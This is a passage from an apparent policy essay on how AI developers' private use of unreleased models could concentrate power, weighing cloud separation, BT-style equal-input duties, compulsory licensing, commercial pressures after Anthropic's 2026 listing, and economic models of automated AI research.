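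Even that guess is unreliable, because some training methods also make a model generate huge amounts of text that no customer reads. The cloud provider couldn't tell from the traffic whether the text was training code, a pricing plan or letters to legislators. Ashdown rents from two providers, so it could also divide the work so that neither sees all of it.

What separation adds is a witness outside the company. The cloud division of an integrated company sees the same things but works for the people who want to keep the secret. An independent landlord has less reason to protect them, though it also has no particular reason to tell anyone. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies should check the identity of foreign customers and report the training of large AI models. Ramzanali's bill would make the identity checks final and delete the reports, which civil society groups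 had criticised as impractical and unrelated to any proven risk. This is a little odd, since Ramzanali's later essay gives "unauthorized AI training" as one reason for checking identities. In any case, an American developer would not be a foreign customer. (A duty to report can also fall on the developer itself, which is a separate kind of rule.)

Without a neutrality rule, a cloud provider could generally turn a developer away because it disapproved of what the developer was doing, as long as it wasn't breaking a contract. Ramzanali's rule would forbid a provider to discriminate among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality. Suppose two developers each ask for 20,000 processors for a year. One sells its model and the other only uses its model privately. If "similarly situated" refers only to the service they request, the provider has to accept both. If it also refers to purpose,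 the provider could reject the private user under a general policy.

The bill doesn't define the phrase. Providers would have to publish their policies on denying service, so Ramzanali evidently expects some refusals to be lawful. The accompanying plan describes the rule as protecting customers who seek "lawful and reasonable use", though those words don't appear in the bill's neutrality section. Private use of an AI model is lawful, and it is hard to see why a court would call it unreasonable. I think a provider that refused to serve Ashdown because of its private use would probably lose in court.

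Neutrality weakens part of the case for separation as a restraint, because a neutral cloud provider has to serve the developer even if separation has freed it from the developer's interests. A legislature could avoid this by listing purposes for which a provider may or must refuse service. Without such a list, the provider limits private use mainly through the price it charges.

A cloud supplier might not want to do more to restrain a developer, even if it could. Microsoft won't lightly turn OpenAI away, given how much computing OpenAI has promised to buy from it. The supplier's independence is more useful to a government, because a separate company has less reason to delay obeying a court order to cut a developer off than a division of the developer's own company would.

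### BT and the equal-input duty

Some older remedies, unlike separation, regulated how a firm used its own products. In Britain, the telephone company BT owned most of the local lines and competed with operators that rented them. *Consultation on exemptions and agreements to BT’s Undertakings*, by the communications regulator Ofcom, records that BT offered legally binding undertakings in September 2005. Ofcom accepted them instead of referring the markets to the Competition Commission for investigation.

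The central duty was "equivalence of inputs". Under the consolidated text from BT (2014), BT had to supply a given product to every communications provider, including its own businesses, at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same ordering systems. "The same" meant "exactly the same", apart from trivial differences and a list of exceptions. From the day a product was ready for competitors, BT had to use that version for its own new customers and then move its existing customers to it.

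BT also had to share the same commercial information with everyone, including plans for product development and launch dates. The Second Circuit refused to impose a similar duty on Kodak, and an American court would be unlikely to create one now. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a case in which internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for access to its lines while charging its own retail customers low prices. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to sell them wholesale access. A legislature would have to create such a duty, or a regulator would have to negotiate it, as Ofcom did.

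An equal-input duty would require Ashdown's tutoring service to reach the new model through the same API as other companies' services, on the same day and at the same price. That would end any head start for Ashdown's applications. But if the duty followed the British definitions, it would do little to restrain Ashdown's own use of the model for research, strategy or lobbying. BT's undertakings don't count a company as a communications provider insofar as it buys network services for its "own private use". The duty concerned businesses that served the public, and on its face it didn't cover the telephones in BT's own offices.

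A legislature could remove that exclusion and require a developer to offer outsiders any model that its staff use for work. It would then have to decide what counts as the same product. A telephone line changes little from month to month, but a developer may have hundreds of unfinished versions of a model and may train special ones for single projects. Ofcom, which faced a milder version of this problem, said it would have been inappropriate to name every covered product at the outset because it wanted to reach a settlement quickly.

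A rule requiring equal prices could also fail. Ashdown could charge everyone $1,000 a question, including its own researchers. Outsiders would have to pay, but Ashdown would only be moving money between its own accounts. To prevent this, the regulator would need to control the price as well as require it to be equal.

Competitors were willing to try the British duty. Energis, a rival operator, had called for BT to be separated and doubted that equivalence could work. It told Ofcom that the draft undertakings would leave BT's conflict of interest in place but might mitigate it, and it supported them as a big improvement. BT later reorganised Openreach, the division that ran its local network, and asked Ofcom to vary the 2005 undertakings, according to BT's notice to the regulator. BT notes in another document that the undertakings are no longer in effect.

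### AT&T and the 1956 decree

The other strong remedy is compulsory licensing, which requires a company to let others use its technology. In 1956 the American government settled an antitrust case against the Bell System, the telephone monopoly owned by AT&T. The government had accused Bell, which made its own equipment, of shutting other manufacturers out of the market. The settlement, a consent decree, required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those that had nothing to do with telephones.

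Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied how other inventors used the patents. They matched each Bell patent with similar patents held by others and compared the later innovations that built on each group. The matched patents were exposed to the same economic and scientific changes but were not subject to the decree, so the decree probably caused any difference that appeared after 1956. They found a lasting increase in innovation building on Bell's patents. The working-paper version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) put the increase at 17 per cent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

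But the increase occurred only outside telecommunications, probably because the decree let Bell keep both its telephone companies and its equipment maker, Western Electric. A newcomer could use Bell's patents to make telephone equipment, but its main customer would be Bell, which already owned a supplier. Newcomers in other industries didn't have this problem, and the decree largely kept Bell out of those industries. If this explanation is right, sharing technology works best in markets that the monopolist doesn't control, which is a reason to combine licensing with separation. However, this evidence comes from only one decree, and it concerned patents.

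A patent is already public, so a licence only has to give permission to use what anyone can read. To license a private AI model, Ashdown would have to hand over the trained model or let outsiders use it on its servers. The licensees would also need enough processors to run it. Models become outdated quickly, too. Some of Bell's patents were useful for years, but a single compulsory licence for everything Ashdown has in July might be worth little once Ashdown finishes its next model.

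To keep the private lead small, the duty would have to apply to each new model. Ashdown might then spend less on models, since competitors would get each one as soon as it was finished. Narechania and Sitaraman quote the Supreme Court's concern in *Trinko* that forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and its competitors from investing. The Bell study is a weak test of this concern because the free licences covered only patents Bell already held.

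### Models withheld for safety

Both remedies could force a developer to release models it has withheld for safety. This seems to me a decisive objection to any rule that automatically makes developers hand over trained models, because nobody can reliably take back a copy once a competitor has it.

This objection is weaker against an equal-input duty that works through an API, because the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. A developer can also meet the duty by reducing its own use. If Ashdown thinks its new model is too dangerous for outsiders, it could bar everyone from using it, including its own managers and lobbyists. Some people who worry about secret concentrations of power would welcome that. But safety researchers still have to run a dangerous model to find out what it does, so the law would need an exception for testing, and Ashdown could be tempted to classify most of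 its research as testing.

A limited group, such as independent researchers or public agencies, could also get access. Even without a general release, outsiders would then know what the model could do, and Ashdown would lose its exclusive access. The risk of theft would still rise with each additional user, and whoever chose the group would have considerable power.

BT's undertakings suggest what an exception might look like. BT could treat its competitors differently on matters of national, crime-related or physical security, and where this protected the network's operation. It could add other security requirements if Ofcom agreed. An AI equivalent would be much harder to police, because a developer knows far more about its private model than the regulator does, and the developer gains if the regulator accepts that the model is dangerous. I would want the regulator, or someone it trusts,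 to test the model before the regulator grants an exception.

### Whether separation encourages secrecy

Separation could also make developers keener to keep their models private, depending on which version a legislature chose.

A rule that only separated a developer from its rich parent company would push it towards selling access to its models, for the reasons given earlier about investors. A ban on entering other AI markets would do the same, since selling access would be one of the few businesses left to it. But rules that apply only to models on sale discourage selling. If Ashdown has to serve every competitor on equal terms as soon as it opens an API, it has one more reason not to open one. This matters little while sales bring in most of a developer's money, but it would matter more if the developer came to value its own use of its models above that revenue.

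One provision of Ramzanali's bill would directly reward secrecy. The bill forbids a cloud provider to own a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, but it exempts models that the provider uses solely to improve its own operations and doesn't offer to customers. This exemption is sensible for software that schedules servers or detects faults, but the bill doesn't limit how capable the model may be or define "operations". An independent Amazon Web Services could arguably train a frontier model and use it privately for years, breaking the law only when it began to sell access.

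The bill also doesn't apply to private clouds, the data centres that a company runs only for its own use. Ramzanali explains that companies of all sizes have their own computers and that including them would make the law harder to administer. The plan acknowledges that developers such as Meta could therefore remain vertically integrated. Anthropic could also build its planned data centres, and would then have fewer outside cloud providers to pay and fewer able to monitor it.

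Google could even keep its models, chips and data centres together if it stopped renting computing to others. This is unlikely for now, because Google would lose a business with revenue of more than $40 billion a year, by Ramzanali's figures. A ban on owning data centres, one of the variants the AI Now Institute lists, would remove the option if it covered private data centres.

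## The case that private use gives no decisive advantage

Some people doubt that private use could give a company unusual power, whoever owns the chips and the cloud. Several developers have models of similar quality, so no private model stays unique for long. Developers also have to sell their models to pay for the next ones. Methods spread as staff change jobs and competitors copy each other's work. The scarcest inputs to AI are chips, electricity and buildings, which most developers don't control. If these arguments hold, legislators don't need to worry about private use and can decide on separation for other reasons.

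### Ferguson and the weekly releases

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson made part of this case in August 2026, when he called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His evidence was that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were releasing new models almost every week. He saw larger risks in chips, energy and construction, where an existing monopolist could squeeze developers, or a company could buy control of something they all need. He wouldn't say whether four or five large developers were enough, but he thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling.

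Ferguson was talking about competition for customers, and frequent releases are decent evidence of that. They are much weaker evidence about private use, because they don't show how old a model is when it goes on sale. Suppose Ashdown finishes a model every month and releases each one six months later. Outsiders would see a new model every month, just as they would if Ashdown released each one the day it was finished.

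Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing a change in the delay. If Ashdown stretched it from three months to nine over a year, customers would receive only six months of progress that year. But Ashdown could fill the gaps with cheaper versions and small updates, which also count as releases. If its internal research were speeding up, it could lengthen the delay without slowing its releases.

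In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). If releases overlap, Anthropic presumably has a better model in progress whenever it puts one on sale.

Ferguson's point about falling costs also needs qualifying. A Bloomberg Opinion column claims that building AI models is getting more expensive. Both can be true, since matching last year's best model is getting cheaper while building this year's best costs more than ever. The private lead depends mostly on the cost of building the best model.

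### The pressure to sell

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so outsiders can now see how badly a leading developer needs revenue. Its amended filing shows that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Over the same period, an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*.

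More recent figures look weaker still, though they cover only American businesses whose spending the company Ramp can track. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (econlab, 2026) used that data and found that spending on Anthropic's models grew by 0.5 per cent in October and spending on OpenAI's by 2.1 per cent. The average price of AI output fell by 21 per cent in a month.

Meanwhile, Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. These commitments run well past 2030. Bloomberg Opinion puts the combined expected spending of OpenAI and Anthropic on data centres, chips and computing power at $1.3 trillion through the end of 2030, or roughly $300 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter sales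 are $68 billion. OpenAI told investors in October that its sales had reached an annual rate of $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Their combined sales would have to more than double just to cover the computing.

Customers also have cheaper alternatives in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four estimates of how much business these models take, all measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), vary widely. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* gives figures from the consultancy Capgemini for OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* covers a similar service run by Vercel. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report from an investor in Anthropic, estimates the share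 for businesses in general, and Bloomberg Opinion cites a survey of 200 companies.

| Where the estimate comes from | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 72 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Vercel's gateway, August 2026 | 56 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Survey of 200 companies, September 2026 | More than a third | Not given |
| Businesses in general, 2026 | 19 per cent | 4 per cent |

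OpenRouter and Vercel make it easy to switch models, so their customers are probably keener than most on cheap ones. The estimates agree much better on price. In each row that gives both shares, the figures imply that an open-weight token costs 82 to 87 per cent less than a closed one. Businesses still pay roughly six to eight times as much per token for closed models, presumably because they think those models are better. A developer that withholds its best model puts that premium at risk, because the models it still sells are closer in quality to the ones customers can download.

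### Whether older or restricted models could pay for a withheld one

A developer could try to avoid this by selling last year's model and keeping the new one. Some evidence suggests it would soon lose customers. Most tokens on Vercel's gateway go to models that have been available for less than four months, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arrived there in September, it cost twice as much per token as its predecessor, yet within two days it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models.

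Other evidence suggests that many customers don't need the best models. In a survey of 100 technology executives that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in early 2026, only 46 per cent of OpenAI's customers used its latest models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that many companies stayed with older models that worked well enough.

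Vercel's August figures are better evidence, because they cover a period when Anthropic sold its most capable model alongside a cheaper one. Nine in ten of the teams that used Claude Fable 5 cut back their use of it, and more of them moved to Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model. Fable 5 then accounted for 4.9 per cent of all spending on the gateway, and Anthropic's models together for 64 per cent, so withdrawing Fable 5 would have directly cost Anthropic about 8 per cent of its revenue there. But Opus 5 was also new, so these figures suggest that a developer could keep its very best model private for a while without losing much revenue, but not that it could rely on sales of old models.

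Delaying releases could cost a developer billions of dollars in sales. Suppose Anthropic held back every new model for six months and its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter. If revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, Anthropic would lose about $28 billion of sales. If growth had already slowed to 10 per cent, it would lose about $5 billion. The loss would be larger if customers left.

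Anthropic could afford either sum. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and the share sale and a private placement raised $107.3 billion. About $2 billion of that went to the founders, which left Anthropic with roughly $237 billion. A year of operating costs at the third-quarter rate comes to $70 billion. Adding the commitments due within a year brings the total to $141 billion, which counts some of the computing twice. On these figures, Anthropic could pay its bills for a year without selling anything.

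Investors would hate it, and Anthropic would struggle to raise money again. But they couldn't easily stop it, because the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment to be confident of safety, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). He was talking about safety, but a company that can resist commercial pressure for that reason can also resist it for others.

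Anthropic's contracts also complicate the argument, because weak sales could increase its private use, at least until it runs out of money. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for large amounts of computing whether or not it uses it. If customers buy less than expected, Anthropic will have paid for capacity it can't sell, and its own research is an obvious use for it.

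A developer could also sell its best model to only a few customers. According to econlab, 1 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from that group. Anthropic has around 250 customers that each bring in at least $10 million a year. Selling only to customers like these could preserve much of the revenue while excluding almost everyone else. Hundreds of other companies would still have access and know what the model could do, but most legislators, journalists and small competitors would have to rely on what those companies told them.

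So the need for revenue makes it hard for developers to withhold everything for years. It does much less to prevent a private lead of several months, which is what the case for worrying about private use assumes.

### Staff, papers and imitation

Anthropic is an example of how methods spread. A group of researchers left OpenAI to found it in 2021 and launched Claude in early 2023, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, has since founded Thinking Machines Lab. A software company testing the lab's Inkling model found it as good as closed models on some tasks, according to IT Brew's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*.

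People who change jobs can take ideas with them even if their old employer never released the model. But they still need money, processors and time to use those ideas, and Anthropic took about two years to bring out its first product. Researchers who join an established competitor could probably have an effect sooner. Fewer ideas might spread this way as AI does more of the work. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Engineers still have to understand the important ideas, but a company that automates its research might need fewer people who do.

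Published research helps competitors too, although a developer that keeps a model secret can also keep the research behind it secret. CCIA, a technology industry trade association, argues in *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025) that open models and more efficient training methods have lowered the barriers to entry, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CCIA was arguing against regulation of its industry, and its examples are now old.

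The most direct form of imitation is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic told investors that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue comes from customers who do this with Claude, according to Globes' *שווי מתחת ל־1.5 טריליון דולר?*. That share of third-quarter revenue would be around $1 billion, so these customers evidently think distillation works.

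But distillation needs access to a model's answers, so it helps competitors catch up with models on sale but gives them little help with private ones. Distillation may even give developers a reason to keep models private. Anthropic is already trying to limit distillation and expects to lose revenue as a result.

A model can be stolen even if its developer keeps it private. Anthropic's prospectus warns about foreign governments, insiders and people who get hired under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A successful theft would end the developer's exclusive access, but the public would be no better off if the thief also kept the model secret.

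### The scarce inputs upstream

Anthropic's warnings to investors give some support to Ferguson's view that the risks lie in chips, energy and construction. The company says it competes for computing with much richer companies, many of which run data centres and design or make their own chips. It also depends on factories in Taiwan, which has most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

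In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by setting out four possible futures that differ in how interchangeable AI models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one. Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four. The high valuations of frontier developers make sense in only one, where models remain distinct and expensive to build.

That analysis is mainly about who profits. A chip company could take most of the profit from a developer's work and still have no access to the developer's best model. To restrain the developer, the chip company would have to refuse to supply it, and long contracts make that difficult. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs until April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

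The argument also makes ownership more important. If control of scarce inputs is what matters, private use by Google, which has its own chips and cloud, is more worrying than private use by Ashdown, and a rule separating Google's businesses would help. Someone who relies on this argument can't also claim that private use is harmless under every ownership structure.

### Whether the leaders could hold back together

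Competition stops a developer from withholding a model only if some competitor releases one as good. The leading developers might all hold back at once, either by slowing the training of new models or by delaying releases while continuing to use the models themselves.

The public debate has been mostly about the first. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training alone. Anthropic has offered to pause if other developers near the frontier do so in a way that outsiders can verify. The State of Brand criticises this offer as a promise that requires the company to give up nothing for now. Wang and Soni report that some analysts don't expect any leading developer to slow down. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

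A joint delay of releases would be easier to verify, because everyone can see when a company puts a model on sale. It would also let each participant keep the benefits of private use. But each could win customers by breaking the agreement, and companies outside it would serve the customers left waiting. Chinese laboratories already produced about three-quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. An agreement among American companies would also risk violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

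The developers wouldn't need an agreement if they all had the same reason to wait. Each might decide that its new models were too dangerous to release, or a government might forbid release. If they kept using the models internally, each would have a private lead and no competitor forcing it to sell. A safety rule that covered only releases could widen the gap between the developers and everyone else. Amodei's promise covers training as well as deployment, so it would avoid some of this problem if Anthropic kept it and its competitors did the same.

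### A few companies with private leads

Suppose five developers each have a private model six months ahead of anything on sale, and the five models are equally capable. None of the developers could easily dominate the rest. A government worried about one developer could ask another for help, and any of the five might expose a competitor's misconduct.

This protects the public best where the five companies' interests conflict, for example over customers or government contracts, and less where they agree. If all five opposed a tax on computing, each could use its private model to lobby against it, and legislators would face five unusually capable campaigns instead of one. That would concentrate power even if no single company had a decisive advantage.

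Measured by sales, the industry is already concentrated. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic gets 55 per cent of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which here gives more than 4,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Ferguson could fairly reply that the shares change quickly, since Google had 21 per cent a year earlier.

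The number of competitors could also fall. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies could absorb their rivals if the AI boom collapses. This creates a tension between two of the arguments against a decisive advantage. As the cost of staying at the frontier rises, developers have a greater need to sell, but fewer of them may survive to match any one company's private model.

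## Whether automated AI research compounds into a lasting lead

Competitors can catch up with a developer that is six months ahead if the developer doesn't speed up. The worry is that private use will speed it up, because its best model will do some of the research behind the next one. Developers already automate some AI research this way. It is much less clear whether the gains compound and, if they do, whether they would stay with one company.

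### The loop when the number of chips is fixed

Chips take a long time to build, so economists who study automated AI research usually hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether software alone could keep improving at a rising rate. They call such improvement a software intelligence explosion.

Let *S* be software efficiency, so that when *S* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Assume *S* is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to a power *r*. If *r* is 1, a company that doubles its cumulative research doubles its efficiency. If *r* is one half, it has to quadruple its cumulative research to get the same gain.

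Now suppose AI systems do all the research. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of its AI researcher on the same chips, so its yearly effort is proportional to *S*. Its cumulative effort is *S* to the power 1/*r*. Dividing yearly by cumulative effort gives the rate at which cumulative effort grows, and efficiency grows *r* times as fast as that. So:

growth rate of *S* = constant × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

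If *r* exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and the growth rate falls even though AI does all the research.

Full automation is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent it.

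### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has seen AI do all of a company's research, so estimates of *r* come from past research by humans. The usual method is to divide the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts annual growth at about 2.5-fold for efficiency and about 2.4-fold for research staff, which gives 1.07.

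Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including those of Erdil and colleagues and of Ho and Whitfill. The estimate from the research organisation Forethought comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The last column of the table shows what each central estimate implies if AI takes over all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. At a steady pace, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) would take 60 months.

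| Estimate | Data | *r* (range) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 123 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 49 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 38 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 34 months |
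| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 21 months |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so we can't tell from the published data whether the loop would accelerate or fade. The central estimates lean towards acceleration, though mostly mild acceleration. At a value of 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small models, to tenfold a year, for everything that goes into a model. If research effort tripled each year, *r* would be 0.37 under the lowest estimate and 2.1 under the highest.

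Besides *r*, Davidson and Houlden's model includes the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns to putting more researchers to work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. The last factor matters for a lasting lead because even a company with a high *r* would eventually run out of ways to make its software more efficient, and its competitors could then catch up.

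The formula also lets quantity substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition. Efficiency has to improve on the tasks AI can already do, and the share of research tasks AI can do at all also has to grow fast enough. Otherwise, the company's huge AI workforce has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks.

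Tadepalli measures that share using the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. The estimate assumes that METR's 96 tasks are a fair sample of AI research, which is a big assumption because many research projects are longer and messier than anything METR can easily time.

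Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency improved too slowly. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges chosen. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 per cent.

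### How computing for experiments caps the speed-up

These simulations leave out the computing that researchers need for experiments. An automated researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, and tests use chips. If a company gets a million automated researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers may have to wait to run their tests.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, research needs labour and computing in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing. When σ is above 1, good researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for instance by designing fewer and better experiments. A common formula for combining computing *K* and labour *L*, here with equal weights, is:

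research effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table starts from one unit of each and then increases labour alone.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite supply of AI researchers only doubles research effort. Any elasticity below 1 caps effort in the same way, and *r* then hardly matters, because better software no longer adds much effective effort. The loop could then take off only if progress would have accelerated even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

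Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time. A company that responds by using far more computing per researcher presumably finds the two fairly interchangeable. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

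They then allowed for the growing size of frontier models. A test on a small model may not show what will happen in a large one, so perhaps progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to frontier size. Each of those gets more expensive as models grow. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding frontier experiments achieves nothing.

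So the same data support nearly opposite conclusions, and the data aren't good. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research used one third as much computing as training for every company and year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

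This last assumption is a particular problem for the lower estimate, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

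Both estimates also describe human researchers. Automated researchers might be better at using small experiments to predict what a large model will do. If they kept improving at this, each chip would yield more useful experiments and the ceiling would rise.

A shortage of computing power could limit the gains at the training stage too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. If that pattern continues, a company could develop better algorithms but lack the chips to benefit from them.

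### From faster research to a longer lead

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a rival, meaning the rival would need four months at normal speed to reach the developer's present position. If the developer then works at twice normal speed for a year, it makes 24 months of normal progress while the rival makes 12, and it ends the year 16 months ahead. At 1.2 times normal speed, it makes 14.4 months of progress and ends 6.4 months ahead.

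The result changes a lot if the rival speeds up as well.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Gap after a year, in months of normal progress | Months the rival needs to cover it at its new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If both companies double their research speed at the same moment, the rival can cover the original gap in two months instead of four. The lead therefore depends on the difference between their speeds, and faster research across the industry could shorten it.

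A rival is more likely to follow after a delay. Suppose research doubles in speed once a company's model reaches a certain level, and the rival reaches it four months after the leader. During those four months the leader makes eight months of normal progress and the rival makes four, so the gap grows from four months of normal progress to eight. Both companies then work at double speed, so the gap stays at eight and the rival remains four calendar months behind.

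If *r* is above 1 and computing power doesn't limit progress, the pace keeps rising and a four-month lead becomes more valuable. The leader's advantage could then grow even though its rival makes the same advances four months later. If *r* is below 1, the pace eventually falls and the delay matters less and less.

The leader can delay its competitors' speedup by withholding the model that automates its research, unless they have something similar. But it then gives up revenue that could have bought more chips. Spending revenue on chips is another feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model, and probably an important one in practice.

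The calculation of the lead also depends on a company keeping up twice the normal speed for a year, and doubling its research effort once would not be enough. Suppose research effort at both companies triples every year, and automation also doubles the leader's effort. The leader's research goes twice as fast at first, but as its cumulative research grows, each new month of work adds proportionally less, and the pace falls back toward normal. The leader gains 5.6 months in the first year instead of 12, and its total gain can never exceed ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. If automation multiplied the leader's effort by four, the limit would be about 15 months.

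A capped speed-up would therefore give a worthwhile lead, but not an ever-growing one. For the lead to keep growing, the leader's advantage in research effort would have to keep growing too.

### What the developers reported in 2026

According to the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic published in September 2026, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how automated each was. The company used its own models for the ratings and published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

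The index has risen steeply, but it measures the share of work that Claude leads, not the speed of the work. If the 26 per cent took no staff time and nothing else changed, the same people could do 1/0.74 times as much work, a gain of 35 per cent. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still supervise the work it leads.

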